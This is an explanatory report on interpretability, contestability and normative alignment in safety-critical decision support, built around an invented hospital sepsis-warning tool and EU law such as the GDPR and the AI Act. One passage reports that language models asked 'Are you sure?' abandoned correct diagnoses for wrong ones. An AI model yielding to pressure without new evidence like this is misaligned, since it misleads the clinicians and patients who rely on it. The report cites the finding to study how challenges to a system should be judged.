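# Interpretability, contestability and normative alignment in decision support for safety-critical work

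## What decision support is and what the three requirements ask of it

A decision-support system is software that gives a person advice, a score or a ranking for a decision that the person still makes. Hospital staff use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, air traffic controllers use them to notice converging aircraft, and emergency dispatchers use them to decide which call comes first. The user is the professional who receives the advice and acts on it, and the affected person is the one the decision concerns, such as the patient or the caller.

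Under full automation, a system's output takes effect without human review, as when a bank's software refuses a loan and no employee opens the file. Many systems are only partly automated. Some list options, some recommend one, and some act unless a person stops them in time. Advice that users always follow out of habit also works much like an automatic decision. *Shaping Our Tools*, a chapter by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan on algorithmic tools in the professions, quotes a clause of US law that excludes clinical software from the category of medical devices if, among other things, it lets clinicians "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Whether users can check the basis of a recommendation is a better test of decision support than whether a person is present, because a clinician who cannot check it can only accept or reject the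 recommendation.

Work is safety-critical when a wrong or late decision can cause death, injury or serious damage. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector, Leslie (2019) contrasts a spam filter with a model for detecting cancer in blood samples, and asks for safeguards in proportion to the stakes. Safety-critical work also usually leaves little time. A user may have only a minute to read an explanation, and an appeal that succeeds a week later comes too late to help the patient. Users have long training and often know things about the case that the software was never given. Afterwards, an inquest, a regulator or a court may ask them to account for what they did. Kluttz and colleagues warn that decision tools can reduce professionals' control and still leave them to bear the blame. They cite a 1981 case in which pilots had relied on the graphics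 of a badly designed flight chart. A US appeals court refused to find the pilots free of negligence and apportioned the fault instead.

### An invented sepsis-warning tool

An invented example of decision support is a hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's response damages its own organs. Every fifteen minutes the tool reads a patient's temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, age, latest blood results and pending test orders from the electronic record. It then computes a risk score, which is the estimated probability that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. When the score passes 20 per cent, the tool alerts the patient's nurse, who examines the patient and calls a doctor if she also suspects sepsis. The doctor decides whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. The patient, a 71-year-old woman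 who had bowel surgery two days earlier, may never learn that the tool exists.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats a threshold like the invented tool's 20 per cent as an ethical choice, because it fixes how much risk of error the decision maker accepts. Let *p* be the probability of sepsis, *M* the harm of a missed case and *F* the harm of a needless alert. On the simplest accounting, alerting does less expected harm than not alerting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). A threshold of 0.2 therefore suits a hospital that counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless alert. At 0.05 the ratio would be nineteen to one. Whoever set the tool to 20 per cent took a position on that ratio, perhaps without noticing. Such a position is a normative commitment,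 meaning a value, rule, priority or trade-off that the advice puts into effect, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### The three requirements

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a system gets from its inputs to its output. An explanation is narrower: it is an account of why the system gave a particular output. For the woman of 71, the explanation might be that the score rose from 12 to 31 per cent mostly because her breathing became faster and her blood lactate went up. This explanation is faithful if those two changes actually produced the rise. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For others, engineers compute an explanation after the output is produced, called a post hoc explanation, which may not be faithful. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) warns that fragile methods give a false sense of security and so undermine the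 challenges they should support.

A system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs or rules on stated grounds and the response can change them. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) usefully describes this response as either revising the recommendation or stating what further evidence or argument would justify a change. Being able to override a system's advice does not make the system contestable. If the nurse looks at the patient, finds her well and does not call the doctor, she has overridden the advice, but the tool will sound the same alert tomorrow.

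Recourse is advice to an affected person on what to change about themselves to get a different outcome. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which takes the decision as correct, from contestability, which starts from the possibility that it is wrong. Recourse has little place in the sepsis example, because the patient cannot slow her breathing at will and a lower score would help her only if her risk also fell.

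Writers disagree about the scope of contestability. Huang and Grote define it as giving the affected person enough information to demand that somebody revoke a decision. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI systems to sort cards naming mechanisms for explanation and contestation. The experts tended to group the explanation cards together but put the contestation cards under headings as different as control, appeals, rectification and auditing. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own networks, but the spread is plausible. A broader definition than Huang and Grote's is more useful for safety-critical work, because nurses and doctors have challenges to make as well as patients, and a challenge may concern a rule rather than a single alert.

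The third requirement, normative alignment, is agreement between the commitments a system acts on and those that the people responsible for it have stated and can defend. In Leslie's account, a "normative" belief or value tells people what they should do in the circumstances where it applies. If the invented hospital has written that a missed case counts four times as heavily as a needless alert, someone can check the threshold against that statement. The check needs repeating because priorities shift, for instance during an outbreak. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) requires that decision support be able to change its recommendations when an organisation's legitimate priorities change, and adds that tight safety constraints partly limit how far they can change.

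The words "can defend" go beyond what Freiesleben and colleagues require. They judge decisions by the principles the decision maker has committed to, and leave open whether those principles are morally sound. Their approach has a practical advantage, since a hospital cannot easily dismiss a complaint that it broke its own rule, but it gives no help when the hospital followed a bad rule.

### Meeting one requirement and failing the others

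Suppose that the invented tool is a printed table that gives two points for fast breathing, two for low blood pressure and one for a raised heart rate, with an alert at four points. Any nurse can work out the score by hand. One nurse has a patient whose heart condition keeps his pulse high, so he starts every shift one point closer to an alert. She can identify the line of the table that is at fault, but she has nobody to report it to. The supplier set the table years ago, and the hospital has no procedure for changing it. Nobody at the hospital chose the cut-off of four or considered which errors to accept. The table is as interpretable as a model can be, but it fails the requirements of contestability and normative alignment.

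In a second version of the invented tool, a large learned model displays only a score, with a "disagree" button beside it. A committee reads every objection and has the power to change the model. When the nurse presses the button, she is asked for her reasons. She cannot see which readings went into the score, and the hospital never wrote down when an alert should sound, so she types that the score seems too high. The committee sees only the same score, so it has no basis for judging her objection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that reviewers have guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when the reasons for an individual decision depend on it. It also warns that organisations can earn deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice.

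By the definition above, the button is only a channel for challenges. Contestability depends partly on the other two requirements, but it doesn't require a full explanation. If the screen had shown the inputs, the nurse would not have needed to understand the model to point out that somebody had entered a blood pressure for the wrong patient.

In a third version, the hospital is short of beds, and its managers write a rule that the tool should alert staff about patients from care homes only if they score at least 40 per cent, twice the usual threshold. Engineers implement the rule correctly, and an auditor confirms that the tool matches the document. This invented tool meets the half of normative alignment that an auditor can check. But ward staff never hear of the rule and have no way to question it, and it is hard to imagine a manager defending it to a patient's family.

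In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs accepted factors properly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Publishing the rule would expose this fault without removing it, and people who understood the algorithm would trust it less.

### The reason that moved a decision and the reason that would justify it

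Babic and colleagues base their argument on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act. A normative reason counts in favour of the act by some standard, whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test the donation and notify him. His reason fully explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

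Software has no motives. The counterpart of a motivating reason is a cause, meaning the inputs and calculations that produced the score, and a faithful explanation reports that cause. A justification is an account of why an output is right by some stated norm, whatever produced it. (Huang and Grote reserve the word for the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it affects; here it covers single outputs too.)

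The explanation and the justification can differ even when both are true. Suppose the invented tool sounds an alert for the 71-year-old woman, and a faithful explanation shows that the score jumped when a doctor ordered a blood culture. The justification would be that her breathing rate and blood pressure meet the hospital's written criteria for suspected sepsis. The alert was therefore right, but it was useless because it only repeated the doctor's own suspicion. The next patient may get no alert if no doctor has yet thought of ordering a culture.

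Researchers disagree about how much it matters to know what caused a model's output. Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even when nobody can explain it. Patients have taken paracetamol for decades because they trust the trials and institutions behind it, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Appeal judges review the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without asking what actually led the judge to the decision. On this view, post hoc explanations are presented as the cause of an output but are only rationalisations. The interviews by Schmude and colleagues lend this view some support, since one expert objected that describing how a system works does not establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". Someone who knows only how a score was produced still needs a norm to judge it by.

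This argument works well for deciding whether to treat the patient, but less well for deciding what to repair. In the blood-culture case the alert is right by every test, so a hospital that asked only for justifications would leave the defect in place. Babic and colleagues allow for something similar in a footnote, where they grant that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would matter on appeal. A person who challenges an output needs a normative reason to show that it is wrong, while the people who correct the system need to know the cause to find the fault.

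### Where the demand came from

Some professional software was contestable before anyone used the term. Engineers wrote the rules of traditional expert systems by hand, ideally from the knowledge of skilled practitioners. Kluttz and colleagues note that other practitioners could review and question those rules. Machine learning systems instead derive their rules from data, often in a form that nobody can read, and the rules may change over time.

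Psychotherapy was one of the first fields to face this problem. *Rate My Therapist*, a 2015 paper on software that scored counsellors' empathy from recorded sessions, discussed what therapists and administrators should do when they think the system has misjudged a session. It recommended keeping human supervision and not using the scores as punishment. In *Designing contestability* (2017), Hirsch, Merced and colleagues described an assessment and training tool for psychotherapists and proposed contestability as a design principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. They feared that managers would use such a tool crudely, harming therapists and patients. Kluttz and colleagues summarise their advice as releasing the system in phases to expert users who give feedback, letting users trace each prediction to its basis, and giving them a way to record disagreement.

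A 2019 version of *Shaping Our Tools* applied the idea to clinical decision support, and the chapter published in 2020 applied it to software that lawyers use to sort documents for litigation. The chapter's central claim is that users should be able to challenge the tool from within it, as part of their ordinary work, whereas policies built on explanation leave challenges to appeals and exceptions elsewhere. The chapter describes contestable design as a research agenda that did not yet have settled techniques.

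Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's 2016 data protection law, lists a right "to contest the decision" among the safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. Huang and Grote trace the discussion of contestability in algorithmic decisions to that law. The law protects the affected person, whereas designers had mostly had the professional in mind. In the invented hospital, the professional is a nurse with a minute to spare, and the affected people are a family who may take months to frame a complaint. Serving both takes more than an appeal form added at the end. This fits the view, which *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* credits to Bamberger, Mulligan and Wang, that contestability has to be a property of the whole system.

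The people responsible therefore start by settling who may challenge what and which legal duties apply. They then write down the rules and check them, choose explanations that give grounds for a challenge, and build a model whose reasoning they can correct. Next, they test the system with users, set up a procedure for handling challenges, and judge whether the system meets the three requirements.

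## Deciding who can challenge what, and on what grounds

Australia's voluntary AI ethics principles include contestability, which calls for a "timely process" through which people can object to the use of a system or its results when the system significantly affects individuals, groups or the environment. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) showed a summary of the principles to 21 scientists and engineers at the country's national science agency and asked which ones mattered in their work. Contestability came up in 8 of the interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety. The wording of the contestability principle may partly explain the difference. An engineer cannot check whether a process is timely without a time limit, and "people" could mean anyone from the nurse at the bedside to a patients' charity.

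Many organisations had raised such questions when the Australian government consulted on a draft in 2019. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions that touched on contestation or redress. The submissions left four policy decisions open: what people may contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review follows. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner and colleagues, 2025) uses a related distinction from the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban. A contestation standard states only that a right to contest exists, while a contestation rule sets out the details in advance, such as what notice people must receive and the time limits for complaints and responses. The Australian principle is a standard, so a hospital that wants to test its tool needs a more detailed rule.

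For the invented sepsis tool, one rule might read: "While a patient is on the ward, a nurse may challenge any reading behind an alert on the ground that it is wrong. The nurse in charge must confirm or correct the reading within fifteen minutes, and the tool must then recompute the score." The hospital can test this by entering a false blood pressure in a practice record, asking a nurse to challenge it, and timing the response. The rule states who may challenge what, on what ground, what must happen in response and how soon, and the hospital has to choose each of these.

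### Who may challenge

Nurses and doctors see the alerts, so they are likely to notice most errors that show at the bedside, but colleagues who never see an alert may know something the users don't. For example, a laboratory scientist might discover that an analyser has been giving falsely high lactate results all morning. If only users could challenge the system, she would have no way to contest the scores based on those results.

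Patients have the most at stake but often have the least chance to challenge a decision. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, notes that people in septic shock or under sedation cannot challenge anything. Relatives or other representatives therefore need the right to do it for them, usually after the harm has happened. Patients also need to know that there is something to challenge. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that the right to contest creates a duty to tell every patient when a professional has used advice from an AI system. The invented hospital fails that duty, since its patients may never learn that the tool exists. Participants in the focus groups behind *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to dispute or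 correct an AI recommendation, though focus groups cannot show how many patients would do so.

Some faults don't show in any single case. If the tool misses sepsis more often in one ethnic group, no patient can tell that from her own record. Several of the submissions Lyons and colleagues read therefore asked for class actions, and for lawyers, public bodies and other groups to be able to contest a decision on someone's behalf. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to include people whom an algorithm might affect in future. A regulator can go further than any of these parties by comparing records from several hospitals.

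Letting more parties challenge decisions takes up staff time, and one submission raised the concern that many objections at once would block decisions. A hospital can limit this burden by letting each party object only on grounds it can support, which is safer than shutting parties out.

### What they may challenge

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, distinguish challenges to an output, to the reasoning that led to it from a particular input, and to the model as a whole. They set aside challenges to inputs as trivial, because correcting an input requires no change to the model. That makes sense in research on models, but a contestability requirement has to cover inputs explicitly, because a wrong reading on a hospital ward may be the most urgent error and the easiest to correct.

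Rules should also be listed separately, because they are often set outside the model, in a settings file or a ward protocol. Examples are the 20 per cent threshold and the rule that the nurse calls a doctor only if she also suspects sepsis. Ploug and Holm would let patients contest this kind of arrangement, which they call the division of diagnostic labour between the system and the professionals.

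People may also object to using the system at all. Hirsbrunner and colleagues observe that existing accounts of contestability typically start after somebody has decided to build or buy a system, and that outsiders have no clear way to contest a purchase. They should have one, as Liu's history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows. This score was built into a widely used electronic health record and deployed at hundreds of US hospitals. Researchers at one academic medical centre found that its area under the curve was 0.63, against a reported 0.76 to 0.83. This figure measures how reliably a model ranks patients with sepsis above patients without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. Even if doctors had successfully contested individual alerts, they would not have reached the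 missed cases, because those produced no alerts.

### When, and with what response

A challenge to a rule or to the purchase is least disruptive before deployment, when nobody yet depends on the tool. During care, a challenge to a reading has to be settled within minutes, and the nurse must remain free to act on her own judgement while she waits. Where the whole decision takes seconds, as it can in air traffic control, a challenge has to come before or after it. Afterwards there is time to argue, but the hospital must have kept the readings, the score and the version of the model.

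Liu cites a study of another warning system, TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at several sites. Among patients with sepsis alerts, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Faster confirmation may not have caused the difference, since staff may confirm the clearest cases fastest, but the result is still a reason to set deadlines for clinical challenges in minutes, not days.

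An independent publication reported the Epic model's poor results, but this did not oblige the manufacturer or the hospitals to reply by any date. The manufacturer did later replace the model. Liu uses "contestability" only for the right to raise a challenge and proposes "answerability" for what should follow: a named person who must respond, the reasons and evidence due, the events that reopen a decision, and a route to revision. A requirement needs to cover all of this, whichever term it uses. The named person must have authority over what is being challenged, since a ward manager cannot retrain a supplier's model. Some reviews should start without a challenge, for example when the override rate crosses a limit the hospital set in advance, or when the supplier updates the model. A refusal is an acceptable response if it is explained and recorded.

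The choice of reviewer depends partly on how quickly a decision must be reviewed. Internal review is practical because the organisation that runs the system can usually reverse the decision. Courts, regulators and ombudsmen are more independent, but the submissions to the Australian government described going to court as slow and expensive. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists argued that existing complaints bodies should remain the main route for disputes about medical care. That would suit a family's complaint about late treatment, but it would not help a nurse who needs to challenge a wrong reading immediately.

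### Override, feedback, veto, appeal and recourse

Suppose the invented tool sounds an alert for a man of 44 who is breathing fast because of an asthma attack. The doctor examines him, finds no infection and overrides the advice by withholding antibiotics. If she then clicks a "poor alert" icon and the supplier counts the clicks each quarter, she has given feedback, but nobody is obliged to reply. European data protection law contains a similar gap. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that the right to express a point of view about an automated decision obliges nobody to act on that view, and treats the right to contest the decision as separate.

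A veto is the power to stop something without giving a reason. For example, the consultant in charge of the ward might switch off alerts for every patient with asthma, which would also stop the correct alerts and leave the cause of the wrong ones unexamined. A patient who refuses to let the tool monitor him has a veto over his own care. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* distinguishes this right to refuse from the right to contest, stating that "consent is not contestability", and adds that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative.

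An appeal is a late form of challenge that asks another body to review a decision already made. If the man later developed sepsis and the hospital rejected his family's complaint about late antibiotics, the family could appeal to a health ombudsman. Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as broader than appeal or recourse, because it also needs a way to start a challenge and a process of review. Recourse would mean accepting the man's score of 26 per cent as correct and telling him how to lower it, perhaps by drinking more to raise his blood pressure.

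A full challenge begins when the doctor writes that asthma explains the fast breathing and attaches a breathing test result, and the hospital's clinical safety team has to answer her. Overrides can lead to such challenges. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) note in *Contestable AI by Design* that the system can also learn from users' corrections. According to Liu, dismissed TREWS alerts had consequences for the institution only where somebody measured and reviewed the pattern of dismissals. When a model raises alerts on nearly a fifth of patients, a dismissal may reflect disagreement or just fatigue. A screen that prompted users to select a reason with a single tap would help reviewers tell which.

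### Four grounds for a challenge

A ground is a reason that someone else can check for thinking an output or rule is wrong. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten large language models on written patient cases. When the testers asked "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information, the models changed more right diagnoses to wrong ones than the reverse, so their overall accuracy fell. The sepsis tool is not a language model, but a committee that accepted challenges made without grounds would run the same risk.

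The simplest ground for a challenge is a wrong fact. A nurse types a temperature of 39.8°C when the thermometer showed 36.8°C, and the score rises. Somebody checks the record, corrects it and reruns the score, and no other patient's score changes. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) describes a mismatch that the patient is well placed to notice, in which the model's explanation lists a test as important but the patient knows she never had it.

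An inference can be wrong even when all the facts are right. Suppose the tool treats a pending order for a certain blood test as a sign of infection, but staff on the surgical ward order that test for everyone before an operation. On that ward, the order is no evidence of infection, even though it was correctly recorded. Leofante and colleagues argue that a person can contest an output without an explanation but needs one to contest the reasoning, and that a list of the most influential inputs will not always be enough.

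Relevant information may be missing altogether. A patient takes beta blockers, medicines that slow the heart, so his pulse stays at 85 while an infection spreads. The invented tool does not read the list of medicines, so it gives him a score of 14 per cent and raises no alert. Every reading is correct, and the score may be reasonable given those readings. The pharmacist can still challenge it on the ground that the tool left out a fact that would change the conclusion. People therefore need to be able to challenge the absence of an alert as well as an alert.

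Finally, the rule itself may be wrong. Doctors on a cancer ward, whose patients have little defence against infection after chemotherapy, might count a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless alert, rather than four times, which would lower the threshold from 20 per cent to 10. They would be disputing a normative commitment, not a calculation, so more accurate readings would not settle the matter.

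The grounds for a challenge can overlap. Leofante and colleagues imagine a bank that lends only to applicants in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can complain that the bank ignored the reason for her break, and a manager who reads the rules can object to how they define continuous employment for everyone. The suggested remedy, an exception for parental leave or training, would satisfy both. Challengers should therefore be able to choose the ground that fits best and let the reviewer reclassify it. The classification still matters because it determines who has to act. The nurse in charge can correct a temperature, but changing a threshold requires a committee. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of a correct decision, which matter when a hospital chooses its explanations, but a nurse doesn't need a formal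 definition to state any of these grounds.

### Four definitions and what they leave out

Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, during design and development as well as after a decision. In a systematic literature review, they identified five features of such systems, including explanations and requests for human review, and six development practices, including quality assurance after deployment. No other definition in this report covers the lifecycle as well, but "intervention" is broad enough to include an off switch. They also report the legal scholar Sarra's stricter view that contesting a decision means engaging with its substance through an exchange of arguments, though their short definition doesn't require this.

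Lyons and colleagues define contestability as the ability to contest decisions. They draw the steps from the submissions they studied: notice of the decision and the chance to contest it, an explanation, a way to request review, the review, and a new outcome. A hospital could write down a procedure close to this, but it would mostly serve the affected person after the event. Only some submissions from the health sector discussed how clinicians might contest an output within the system. The sample leaned towards universities and companies, and the researchers warn that many voices are missing, including those of vulnerable communities.

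Ploug and Holm's definition is most detailed about information. It gives patients a right to effective contestation, which they describe as contesting a decision "through a demand for an adequate explanation". Patients may contest the use of personal data, potential bias, the system's performance and the division of labour. The right covers thirteen items of information, including the sources of the data, the alternative diagnoses with their probabilities, and who is legally responsible. Ploug and Holm argue that these requirements would not make a system less accurate, because nobody has to be able to follow every calculation. They are less clear about what the hospital must do if a patient has the information and still disagrees. In their later paper, they grant that effective contestation goes beyond explanation and may include a second opinion. Neither paper sets out what a nurse or doctor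 may contest.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability formally by two conditions. The first, on explanations, requires that for every decision *d* and every stakeholder *s* there is an explanation *r* = *E*(*d*) that *s*, given their capabilities *P*(*s*), can turn into an available challenge *c*. The second, on the system, requires that for every stakeholder there is at least one input *x*, with output *d* = *A*(*x*), for which a challenge succeeds, written φ(*c*, *d*, *A*) = True. A challenge succeeds if somebody corrects *d* or changes the system *A*. An overall measure adds the two conditions, with weights, to the lowest success rate of any stakeholder.

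Taking the lowest rate is a good idea, because excellent service for doctors then cannot make up for poor service to patients. The weakness is in φ, which records whether a challenge changed something and not whether it deserved to. A sepsis tool that cancelled its alert whenever anyone objected would do very well on this measure, and some of its patients would die. The condition on the system is also easy to meet, since one success per stakeholder is enough. Grounds would fill the gap, if a challenge counted as handled well when the reviewer accepted a sound ground or refused an unsound one with reasons. (The same paper's contestability score is a separate questionnaire for judging finished systems.)

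### Is contestability a property of software at all?

Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that contestation is a social practice, and object that researchers have looked for contestability in software instead. They take the term from sociology, where it means an organised human activity held together by shared know-how, rules and purposes. Whistleblowing and quality control are older examples. People must be competent to contest and must work in an organisation whose culture allows it, and both the competence and the culture take years to build. They add that designers have a motive to treat objections as a means of improving a system, and so may never consider abandoning it. The argument is mainly conceptual, though they also draw on years spent inside projects such as one on AI for police intelligence in Germany. They acknowledge that observations of contestation in deployed systems are scarce.

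Much of this objection is right, and the history of the Epic model supports it, since outside researchers exposed the fault without relying on an on-screen button. But the software's design can still prevent a challenge. If the tool overwrites its readings every fifteen minutes, even a very good complaints committee cannot find out what produced last night's score. Alfrink and colleagues accordingly treat contestability as both a quality of the system and a practice of the people who develop it. Contestability can also be tested despite the objection. Hirsbrunner and colleagues themselves sketch a scheme that breaks it down into indicators and then into things an assessor can observe, such as a process for correction.

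The hospital therefore has to write requirements for people as well as for the tool, and run its tests on a working ward at night with usual staffing. No requirement will make a junior nurse willing to contradict a tool her consultant chose, but the hospital can at least give her a named person outside the ward's chain of command to write to.

### Requirements for the invented sepsis tool

The periods in the table are invented, and the law may require shorter ones. Care continues at the clinician's discretion while any challenge is open. Each row can be tested as described for the false blood pressure, by submitting a sample challenge and checking who answered, when, and whether the answer gave reasons and could change anything. The hospital would also add reviews that start without a challenge, such as one after every update from the supplier.

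| Party | What they may challenge, and on what ground | Deadline for the challenge | Response owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (nurse or doctor) | A reading or a score: wrong fact, missing information or wrong inference. The threshold: wrong rule. | Readings: while the patient is on the ward. Scores: 30 days after the alert or the missed case. Threshold: any time. | The nurse in charge confirms or corrects a reading within 15 minutes, and the tool recomputes the score. The clinical safety team answers on a score within 2 working days. The committee that owns the threshold rules on it within 30 days. |
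| Colleague (such as a pharmacist or laboratory scientist) | Readings or scores for several patients: wrong fact or missing information. | As soon as the colleague learns of the problem. | The safety team warns the wards within 1 hour, names the affected patients within 24 hours, and decides within 30 days whether the model needs a new input. |
| Affected person, or a relative | The record, the score or the way staff used it: any of the four grounds. | From admission until 12 months after discharge. | During the stay, a senior doctor reviews the case the same day. Afterwards, the hospital explains in plain words within 20 working days what the tool showed and what staff did, corrects the record if it was wrong, and offers review by a doctor from another hospital. |
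| Group (such as a patients' charity) | A rule, a pattern of errors or the use of the tool at all: wrong inference, missing information or wrong rule. | During a 60-day consultation before deployment, and at each yearly review. | The hospital board publishes a reply within 60 days, with error rates for the group concerned, and either changes the rule, withdraws the tool or gives its reasons for refusing. |
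| Regulator | Anything above, and the handling of earlier challenges: any of the four grounds. | Any time. | The hospital hands over the records within 10 working days, or within 24 hours if patients may be at risk, and reports what it has changed or why it has changed nothing. |

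## Finding out which legal duties apply

A hospital may promise its patients more than the law requires but not less, so it needs to know the legal minimum before it settles its requirements. That minimum depends on the country and sector, on whether the tool leads to a decision about an identifiable person, and on whether a human being really takes that decision. It also depends on whether the law classes the tool as a regulated product, as a listed high-risk use or as neither, and on whether the organisation is the tool's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, or its deployer, which uses it at work. Finally, it depends on when the provider first sold that model and whether the design has changed since. The dates in the law need particular care because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital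 Omnibus on AI, moved several of them in July 2026.

### Whether a person really takes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions that use health data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore provides a right to contest some automated decisions, but no general right to contest advice from software.

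In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Companies that sell scores had argued that a score is not a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would describe its method only in general terms. Had the Court ruled the other way, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

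The ruling was about loans, and a court might treat a hospital ward differently, but it suggests asking how far a clinician who nominally makes a decision relies on the score. In the invented sepsis example, the nurse examines the patient and the doctor weighs her findings along with the score, so the decision to treat is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. But if doctors on a very busy ward prescribe antibiotics whenever the tool sounds an alert, the score determines the outcome much as SCHUFA's did. In guidance revised in 2018, European data protection authorities similarly said that the person who reviews an output must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Staff may often agree with the tool because it is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they follow it blindly. Better evidence is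 whether they have the time and information to disagree, and whether they do so when it is wrong.

A case in which the tool raises no alert is harder to classify. When a patient scores 14 per cent, nobody sees the result. The hospital can argue that nurses still make their usual rounds, so the software decided nothing. That argument would be much weaker if the hospital had cut the rounds because it trusted the tool.

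Even where Article 22 does not apply, patients can ask to see their data and have errors corrected, so they have some legal backing when they challenge a wrong fact. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence that would warrant reversing a decision. These rights are seriously limited in safety-critical work because the GDPR does not cover the data of people who have died and leaves that to national law. A family that wants to know why treatment came too late may have to go to a complaints body or a court instead.

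### What the organisation must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions covered by Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted these words in February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs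 the interests on both sides.

The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. An organisation that offers a post hoc explanation without checking it against the model takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

### How the AI Act classifies a tool

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I covers medical devices, and EU rules generally require such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the supplier of the invented sepsis tool should expect to be covered. A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists these uses, which include sorting emergency calls and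 serving as a safety component in the electricity supply.

A provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the provider must still document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classification, which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

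Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, help the deployer explain an output. This information goes to the hospital, and the article gives patients no right to see it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that allows human oversight. The online guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight* points out that the article lists five things the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 26(2) adds that the deployer must give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need. These provisions protect a nurse's power to override an alert, but they do not oblige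 anyone to answer her when she reports that the alert was wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute. Article 14 of the Act is worded modestly, since a provider can make staff aware of the bias without showing that they resist it.

Of these provisions, only Article 86 gives the affected person a right. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the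 decision.

The right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, and not all of those. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, it excludes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because of product law. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation of how an AI system ranked her emergency call, but not of the sepsis tool that monitored her on the ward.

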